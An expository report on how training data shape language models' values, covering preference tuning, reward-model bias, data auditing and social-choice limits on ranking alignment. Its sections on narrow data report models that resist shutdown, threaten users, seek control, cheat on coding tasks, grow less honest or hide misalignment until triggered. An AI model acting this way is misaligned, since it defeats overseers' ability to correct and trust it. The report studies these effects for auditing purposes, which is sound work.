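A preference set with a wide value gap raises another problem, because real groups disagree. Liu and colleagues studied this with survey questions that the majorities of two groups, defined by party, education or religion, answered differently. They wrote 25 rewordings of each training question and made 11 versions of the dataset, with the share of answers from group one rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each version.

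All the models exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training had covered. If 70 per cent of the answers came from one group, the model sided with that group more than 70 per cent of the time. The effect remained when the researchers used the full probabilities, so it didn't arise only from taking each model's most likely answer, which turns a 70–30 split in probabilities into 100–0 in answers. The exaggeration mostly went away when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

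On questions the training had not covered, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once the mix was more lopsided than about 70–30.

The second team could have this problem with Model B. If 73 per cent of its members prefer frank replies, the finished model may be frank much more often than that, and the minority's preference would be underrepresented.

SFT corrected a model's political lean more easily than DPO did. Liu and colleagues started from 11 versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that did so 99 per cent of the time. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought every version back to about even. DPO on a balanced dataset left each version close to where it had started. DPO brought the most extreme versions back to even only when the opposing group clearly outnumbered the favoured one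 in the preference pairs. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mix of data. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt.

A fair preference dataset therefore won't necessarily make a one-sided model fair. These results come from multiple-choice questions that also appeared, reworded, in the training data. They show how easily a builder can change a model's answers to particular questions, but changing its general outlook may be harder.

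The order of training also affected the models in ways that the final score did not show. Some models had leaned Democratic throughout, while others had first leaned Republican and then switched. When the researchers scaled back the changes that the last stage had made to the weights, the first group changed 1 per cent of its Democratic answers to Republican ones, and the second group changed 59 per cent. Two custom models with the same score on a test of values could still respond very differently to the next round of training.

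### What a reward model inherits

Builders usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the original model's outlook remains after this training, using ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers used reward models to score every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Llama-based reward model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. A Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

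The new study used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. It took the answers from lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as success and skill, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as love and family. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

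The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The two families therefore overlap a good deal. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a ranking drawn at random from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten favourite answers, averaging about 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

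Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, including in versions from before any assistant training. They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then held steady. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference.

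Even that was not always enough. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after about 100,000 pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another group differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a technique designed to preserve more of the original language model. These results concern very short answers, and it is less clear how much a preference for "Freedom" affects the scores of full-length replies. But a small team with a few thousand pairs should assume that its reward model still reflects the base model in many ways.

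The base model then has a second influence, through the formula for reward tuning, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β). Suppose two base models answer the question about the greatest thing with either "love" or "freedom". The first says "love" with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. Both teams use the same preference data, which give "love" a reward one unit higher, and set β to 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.718, the results are:

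- First model: 0.4 × 2.718 / (0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6) = 0.64
- Second model: 0.6 × 2.718 / (0.6 × 2.718 + 0.4) = 0.80

Tuning made "love" more likely in both models, but the same preferences produced different models. The odds of "love" were 2.25 times as high in the second model as in the first, both before and after tuning. For the first model to also reach a probability of 0.80 for "love", its reward gap would have to be 1.81 instead of 1.

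Inherited bias in the reward models can widen the difference. If the first team's reward model gives "love" an advantage of 0.5 and the second team's gives it 1.5, the probabilities become 0.52 and 0.87. DPO avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model, but the starting probabilities still affect the result.

The same applies to Models A and B, even though they share a base model, because each team changes that base with its own documents and conversations before preference tuning.

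### Rewarding good traits directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that the last stage of training can change a model's behaviour broadly when the reward is about values. The studies so far might suggest instead that a model's values are mostly fixed before that stage. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about serious risks and fairness. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation came with its own criteria for a good reply.

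In one example, a user has 50 minutes before an important visitor arrives and wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter, which would require new firmware. In a good reply, the assistant looks for a way to avoid the update or limits it to a few charging robots, plans how to reverse the change, and says plainly what could still go wrong.

The researchers made such conversations 5 per cent of the data for reinforcement learning and left the rest unchanged. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computation. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and usefulness in health. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

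A narrower run, in which the 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health, gives better evidence that the effect spreads. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and declined significantly on one. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 14 to 40 per cent.

Another control matters more for someone assembling preference data. The researchers kept the same conversations about difficult moral situations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the traits. On a selection of ten tests, this model did not improve significantly on any, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The prompts were not enough alone, and the model learned from the criteria used to judge its replies, which is also the lesson about value gaps.

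Part of the improvement comes from the trait-trained model refusing more often. Its training raised the refusal rate from 13 to 24 per cent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues address this by looking only at cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, but seven of those tests measured the very traits it was trained on. On some of the others, the gain nearly vanished once refusals were excluded. The score on a test for scheming rose only from 0.549 to 0.551, so refusals probably explain most of the improvement there. But on the impossible programming tasks, refusals were rare and the gain remained large.

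The model may also have become better at recognising tests. To check this, the researchers looked at 16 tests built from real users' conversations. The model improved on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure, so the other tests may overstate how much improvement ordinary users would notice.

The training also made good behaviour harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both responded about equally well to a prompt asking for careful advice. The trait-trained model was also less affected by further training on bad medical advice. In that experiment, however, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

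This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini's safety behaviour was mostly in place after SFT. A stage can only teach a value if its data distinguish replies that express it from replies that don't, and the later stages of Gemini's training may have contained little that rewarded different values.

Jagadeesh and colleagues say their traits are a starting point for research and do not settle which values an AI should have. A team with different values could copy the method, but nobody has shown that unusual values would spread to new situations as readily as widely shared ones like honesty. The study used OpenAI's own models and ordinary training data, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

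### Where a small team should spend its effort

Most small teams should give the example conversations the most attention, because they can change a model's stances early in training and a second round can correct a mistake that DPO would leave in place. The team should read the replies on subjects its code of conduct covers, check who or what wrote them, and rewrite the ones that express the wrong values. A few thousand borrowed conversations about other subjects may still pass on the opinions of the model that wrote them, so the team should test the model's values after SFT, before going further.

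Preference tuning is worth the effort for values only if the pairs contain the right contrast. A builder can check this before training, with a method adapted from the one Bhatia and colleagues used:

1. Write a few dozen questions about each value that matters, then find the pairs in the preference set that deal with similar subjects. Software that compares the meaning of texts can do most of the searching.
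2. Have a language model judge how far each reply expresses the value, without telling it which reply won. Check about a hundred of its judgements by hand.
3. Count the pairs in which the preferred reply expresses the value more strongly, the pairs in which it does so less strongly, and the pairs with no real difference.

The third step matters because the value gap measures the size of a difference but not its direction. For example, a team might find 300 pairs about frankness. If 240 show no difference, 35 favour the franker reply and 25 favour the gentler one, a model would learn little from the set, which favours frankness only slightly, as intended. If 150 favour the franker reply and 150 favour the gentler one, the average gap is large, but the opposing preferences cancel out.

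A team that finds too little contrast can create its own pairs. One model should write both replies to each prompt, as in the experiment with 9,453 pairs, so that they are similar in length, style and skill and differ mainly in the value they express. For Model A, the first team could pair a reply in which an assistant accepts correction with an equally fluent one in which it argues to avoid it. A small team could produce as many pairs as that experiment used, but the cheapest way is to use an existing model, whose habits will then appear in both replies.

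The most direct way to check whether the preference data affect a value is to do two short trial runs, one with the preference labels unchanged and one with the labels on the relevant pairs reversed. If the two models answer new questions about the value in the same way, the preference data are not affecting it at these settings. The builder should try other learning rates and other values of β before discarding the data. Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger β led to larger shifts under DPO, the opposite of what the formula predicts for a fully trained model, so the formula is unreliable for choosing β for a short run.

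## What inspecting the training data can reveal

A third party with access to both teams' training data could run the same checks before testing either model. Reading the data would show what each team tried to teach, and some faults are much easier to find there than in a finished model. But data can change a model in ways readers fail to predict, so the third party could not rank Model A and Model B by reading alone.

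### Who made the choices

A preference dataset reflects the people who judged the replies, but many datasets include little information about them. The 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF came from 115 people, and the published version does not show who made each choice.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating of a model's reply to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, answered a survey about their background and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies.

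The ratings show that a model's ranking depends on who is judging. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 Americans choosing one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels chose models that suited the US sample as a whole better but suited non-white people less well. The study compared existing models and did not train new ones on the ratings. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

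If the second team published its judgements in this form, the third party could see whether 73 per cent support for frank replies came from a divided team or from members who were each slightly unsure.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset of the same kind, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so a reader can see how much they disagreed.

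The researchers built it to address a weakness in PRISM and similar datasets. When someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, a good reply might offer religious comfort or secular advice, but models rarely offer religious comfort unprompted. On average, a set of four replies drawn independently from one model included a reply with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. People can't express a preference for a reply they never see, which is an extreme case of a small value gap.

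This weakness predicted the result of training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's replies to favour one outlook at a time, then fine-tuned Llama models on them. The fine-tuned models expressed the chosen outlook better than the originals only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. When the researchers replaced PRISM's replies with sets of four that a model had generated to differ from one another, the win rate rose to between 70 and 90 per cent. GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the models, but it did so for both kinds of reply, so comparing them is still informative. Reading a preference set can therefore show which values a model is unlikely to learn from it.

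### What the choices reward

Finding out what a preference set does teach is harder. One approach is to label each item with a value. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven groups of values from writing in philosophy and ethics and labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand. They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three full datasets. In a check of 500 results, the classifier was right 84 per cent of the time.

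Justice and rights were the rarest values, accounting for 1.76 per cent of the preferred replies in HH-RLHF and the same share of the rejected ones. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84 per cent of the preferred replies and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones. Because the shares are almost identical, these labels mostly describe what the conversations were about and show very little about what the choices reward. In one item labelled as justice, for example, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant asks whether they are sure.

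Obi and colleagues labelled the data by hand and found preferred replies that should never have been chosen, including one that played along with a user who wanted to make society worse for women. They did not train a language model to test whether their labels predicted its behaviour.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined what a reward model had learned from the same dataset. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each conversation for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and then fitted an equation to the reward model's scores:

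reward = a + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + error

Here a depends on the prompt, each f is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is the number of points the feature adds. For harmlessness, w was −0.85 in a version of the reward model that had not trained on HH-RLHF and 2.09 in one that had. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless reply would beat an otherwise similar harmful one in 30 per cent of comparisons without that training and 89 per cent with it.

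The reward model had therefore learned roughly what Anthropic intended. But it gave the higher score to the reply people had rejected in 26 per cent of the pairs it had trained on, so the human labels are an imperfect guide to its scores.

GPT-4 Turbo could not tell which reply was more helpful and harmless in 73 per cent of the pairs. Some of the human choices may also be close to arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people who have to rate greetings or routine facts will give a rating even though it carries no information about their values.

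Both of these methods start from a list of features that the researchers chose. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid this by letting software find the features:

1. A program converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one reply's numbers from the other's.
2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
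3. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare models, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. A builder who mixes the two datasets is therefore training the model on conflicting preferences about refusal.

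The descriptions predicted people's choices better than guessing, achieving about 67 per cent of the improvement that a trained reward model achieved. As a stronger test, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9 per cent on a safety test where guessing would score 25 per cent. One trained after the swap scored 46.2 per cent, with no clear loss on other tests. The researchers did not tune an assistant with the new reward model, so the benefit to a finished model is likely but unproven.

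The descriptions still need careful reading. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the judges placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest people disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to their questions, but a reward model could learn to penalise it even when it is relevant.

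### Narrow data with broad effects

All these methods look for values that someone could recognise in the text, but a dataset can also change a model's behaviour on subjects it never mentions. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated matters. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues' aligned documents failed to prevent it.

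Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code made it broadly harmful, but most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. A program that scanned the two datasets for insecure code would still rate them about equally dangerous.

Other researchers have since produced the effect by training on bad medical advice and on examples of cheating on tasks. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0 to 40.7 per cent. But *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code causes the effect only in versions specialised for programming. The kind of misbehaviour also varies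 with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the narrow examples bring out a bad character that the model had already learned. The persona study found a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning and common to four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Suppressing this pattern during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been trained on harmful data produced misalignment.

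If that is right, the effect of a dataset depends partly on the base model, and a reader who has only the dataset is missing part of the evidence. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In that study, a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well it would score on those questions afterwards.

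These experiments use unusually concentrated data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that training on one narrow subject doesn't represent real training well, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary examples. Most people who build custom models use such a mixture, which should weaken the effect.

Training on ordinary examples can hide misalignment from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless replies. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight usual test questions. When a coding instruction preceded the questions, a substantial share of its answers to two of them were misaligned. Finding the insecure code in the training data would give a tester a reason to try a coding instruction, which a tester with only the model might never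 think to do.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Insecure code looks suspicious, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often in answers to 50 test questions.

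Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student sharing a starting point. The teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student's original model, so training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move its weights toward the same alteration. The group's attempts to pass traits between models with different starting points failed, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

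Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not strictly necessary but makes a large difference. They trained small models on number sequences from teachers that preferred one animal, and compared them with controls whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than every control was, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

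| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed such long training that the student models became worse at predicting ordinary text. Such transfer therefore poses little risk to a builder who uses number-like data from an unrelated model. The risk may be greater with ordinary prose, since political opinions passed between model families in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

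Training text can reveal even less to an auditor when a model is trained by on-policy distillation, another common method. The student model writes the text itself and learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even though they had screened the student's text for references to bears. The preference was transmitted through the teacher's probabilities, which a published collection of texts would not include.

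Testers can also miss a transferred trait if they look only for traits the teacher has. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training a student model on a teacher's number sequences can make the student more likely to show traits related to the teacher's.

### How well readers predict side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575. Each contains about 150 prompts and replies and makes a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When the researchers trained five other models on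 each dataset, 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five.

Machine learning researchers then tried to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. In each trial, they read examples from one dataset and chose one of the eight behaviours. The dataset did cause the chosen behaviour in 63 per cent of trials. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored 86 per cent.

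That score overstates the model's ability, since it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. A stricter question was which of eight behaviours the search had targeted. The model was right 57 per cent of the time and the researchers 21 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing, though a real auditor would have no such list to choose from. AI readers are clearly better at this than people, and this result supersedes the view in *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026) that neither can do it effectively.

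The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so ordinary training data should have more predictable effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same dataset again. Still, the problem occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that the data had made the model less honest.

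### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

An auditor who finds a bad behaviour can look for the training examples that caused it. The most direct test is to change the suspect examples and train again. A late training stage like the one Tice and colleagues used costs less than $100 a run, so testing ten groups of documents separately would cost under $1,000. Repeating pretraining would cost about $40,000 each time, even for a model as small as theirs.

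Retraining does not always show clearly whether particular examples caused a behavior. In Google DeepMind's blackmail experiment, removing the suspect prompts suggested that those examples were harmless, but replacing only the replies suggested that they were largely responsible.

A cheaper method estimates each example's effect without retraining. The gradient g(z) is the direction in which a change to the weights would most quickly increase the model's error on example z. One training step on z moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. If η is the size of the step, the model's error on some later output y changes by approximately:

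−η × g(z) · g(y)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding the results. If the total is positive, training on z made output y more likely. Calculating the gradient for every example takes about as much computation as one more pass through the training data, or about one retraining run. But the formula describes a single step, and the gradients change over the thousands of steps in real training.

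Measures of this kind do contain useful information. Ye and colleagues used a similar one to train a model to write examples that push another model towards a chosen behaviour, and it worked for all eight behaviours tested. It is much less certain that gradients can identify the cause of a broad change in character. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) was still testing whether the gradients of insecure-code examples point in a similar direction to those of the harmful answers that followed.

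Tracing works best when the cause is a recognisable feature of the text, as with the 1,000 LMArena pairs about refusals. With subliminal learning, there may be no particular examples to find. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in their training sequences with a random one, drawn according to how often each number had appeared first in the teacher's answers. In the Pythia models, these sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. The cause was a slight imbalance across the whole dataset, not any single sequence. In such cases an auditor may do better to examine the model itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a transferred trait from the changes to the student's weights, without the training data.

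### What a data record adds to an audit

The most useful part of a data record may be where the text came from. An auditor can't detect a preference for cats by reading a list of numbers, but one who knows which model wrote the numbers can test that model for unusual preferences and then look for the same ones in the student. The record should therefore list the base model, every model that wrote or judged text, and the instructions each received. This would also expose the leakage from AI judges that affected talkie.

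Large companies publish little of this. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the documentation for six model families, including GPT, Claude and Llama. The developers usually explained how people compared replies, but said much less about how they chose and trained those people, selected the prompts or filtered the results. A small team could easily publish a fuller record than any of these developers.

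An auditor also has to decide how much of the data to read. In Baines and colleagues' trading experiment, contrary examples that made up 2 per cent of the data overturned most of what the documents had taught. An auditor who read 100 examples at random would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no contrary ones. If the share were 0.1 per cent, that chance would be 90 per cent, and the auditor would have to read about 3,000 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A small number of documents can implant a behaviour even in a model trained on a very large corpus. An AI model can read all the data, but this helps only if it identifies the harmful examples.

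The third party could use any faults in the records for Models A and B to choose test questions, but the records would not show how either model behaves. With complete data, code and checkpoints, it could repeat part of the training with one ingredient changed, which is the surest way to learn that ingredient's effect.

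## Arguments about what "better aligned" means

To judge whether Model A or Model B is better aligned, the third party would have to choose a target to compare their behaviour with, even if it knew exactly how the two teams made the models and how each one behaves. LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without specifying for whom, how closely and by what standard.

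### Five possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a builder could align an AI with, from a person's literal instructions to moral values. For a custom model, the main candidates are the builder's intentions, the user's wishes, a stated specification, a community's values and what is morally right.

These targets can favour different models. Suppose a woman wants to lend her brother $20,000, most of her savings, to open a restaurant. She asks for a letter setting out the loan and says she doesn't want comments on her decision. Model A, which was trained on stories about AI systems that accept human correction, writes only the letter. Model B, whose code of conduct calls for frank warnings about serious risks, writes the letter and adds a paragraph on what she would lose if the restaurant failed.

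| Target | Question for the third party | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's intentions | Did each model do what its own team wanted? | Tie |
| The user's wishes | Did she get what she asked for? | Model A |
| A stated specification (the second team's code) | Did the reply follow the code? | Model B |
| A community's values | Would the community approve of the reply? | Depends on the community |
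| What is morally right | Was it the right thing to do? | Disputed |

The tie in the first row shows why the builder's intentions are a poor basis for comparing models with different builders. A team that only wants a polite assistant can succeed more easily than one that wants honesty under pressure, so a model may fit its builder's aims more closely just because those aims were modest.

The user's wishes are less clear than they look. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that preferences can be misinformed or harmful, and can also be adaptive, meaning that people who have had little in life learn to want little. If the woman did not realise that other creditors might be paid before her, what she would have wanted with full information might favour Model B.

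A specification is the easiest target for an outsider to check, but it can leave hard cases open. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that in a substantial part of preference data, the stated principles conflict or favour neither reply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the freedom this gives data labellers "alignment discretion". If the second team's code also required respect for users' decisions, two careful auditors could disagree about the loan letter.

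To align a model with a community's values, someone has to decide who belongs to the community. LaCroix separates the people an AI acts for, such as its users and developers, from those it merely affects, and notes that a model can serve one group at the other's expense. Gabriel observes that builders who want to align a model with what is morally right can in practice align it only with someone's beliefs about what is right.

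### One list of criteria, two rankings

Suppose everyone agrees to judge the models by honesty, avoiding harm and respect for user choice, and accepts the following invented scores. (Measuring such things is a separate difficulty.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Respect for user choice | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.77 |
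| Total with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Model A scores higher when all three criteria have equal weight, but Model B scores higher when avoiding harm counts for 60 per cent of the total. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, Model B leads once avoiding harm counts for more than three-sevenths of the total, or about 43 per cent.

Even with equal weights, the ranking can depend on how the tests are designed. Suppose the harm score comes from 100 questions, of which Model A passes 70 and Model B passes 90. If the test's author removes 50 easy questions that both models pass, their harm scores become 0.40 and 0.80. Model B then wins with equal weights, by 0.73 to 0.70, although neither model has changed.

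Counting wins has a similar weakness. Suppose Model A leads on two of three criteria and Model B leads on the other, "avoiding harm". If the third party splits that criterion into physical, financial and psychological harm, and Model B does better on each, Model B leads by three criteria to two.

If one model dominates another, scoring at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, no choice of weights can put the other ahead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this a Pareto improvement. If Model A's harm score rose to 0.90, it would dominate Model B.

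Dominance becomes rarer as the list of criteria grows. If either model were equally likely to score higher on each criterion, independently of the others, one model would dominate in 25 per cent of comparisons with three criteria and 0.2 per cent with ten. Scores on real criteria often rise and fall together, which makes dominance more likely, but two teams that try to teach different values will probably produce models with different strengths.

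When neither model dominates, Sorensen and colleagues recommend publishing every score and stating how any total combines them, so that others can try different weights. They acknowledge that many philosophers reject any weighting because they think some values have no common measure. If honesty and avoiding harm are such values, there may be no answer to which of these two models is better overall.

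### The argument that no neutral ranking exists

Gabriel's work and social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions, supply the materials for a more general argument:

1. Facts about how two models behave do not show which is better without a standard to judge them by.
2. Reasonable people hold different standards, and evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree.
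3. A ranking based on one group's standard therefore takes that group's side.
4. A ranking based on everyone's standards needs a rule for combining them, and different sensible rules give different results.
5. Reasonable people also disagree about which rule to use.

If all five premises are true, any ranking takes a side unless one model is better by every reasonable standard.

The second premise comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who called this kind of disagreement reasonable pluralism. Gabriel concludes from it that building a single moral doctrine into AI would impose that doctrine on people who reject it, even if its supporters were right.

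For the fourth premise, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Call the options X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

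If a first place earns two points and a second place one, Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, Z is eliminated and X beats Y by 12 votes to 11. A third method compares each pair of options separately. X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three and Z beats X by seven, which forms a cycle. Dropping the narrowest result leaves Y first. The same votes therefore produce a different winner under each method.

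The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also following unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and giving no one person the power to decide everything.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can be used to train a model while treating all raters equally. This doesn't rule out a fair vote between only two models, such as Models A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's proof that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts any set of votes, treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds to changes of mind in the right direction.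 But someone still has to decide who votes, and whether people with more at stake should have more votes.

The difficulty can return when a third model is added to the comparison. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity as voters. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. A search for circles like this found them in 51 of the subjects. Ranking the models by their average position avoids circles, but adding one more model then reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

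Such cases are easy to find but not typical. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94 per cent of the time. The figure was 100 per cent for three measures of accuracy, and 81 per cent for one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Honesty, avoiding harm and respect for choice probably conflict more than three measures of accuracy do, but they won't necessarily produce a circular ranking.

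Using scores instead of rankings is another way round Arrow's theorem, though people can then disagree about how much to favour those who fare worst. Suppose two equally large groups of users rate Model A at 0.9 and 0.4, and both rate Model B at 0.6. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of formulas with an adjustable aversion to inequality, α (alpha). For two groups with ratings r₁ and r₂, it is:

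overall score = [(r₁^(1−α) + r₂^(1−α)) / 2]^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and Model A scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. The lower rating counts for more as α grows. At α = 1, the formula becomes the square root of r₁ × r₂, and the two models tie at 0.60. Beyond that, Model B scores higher, and each model's score approaches the rating from its worse-off group, which is 0.6 for Model B and 0.4 for Model A.

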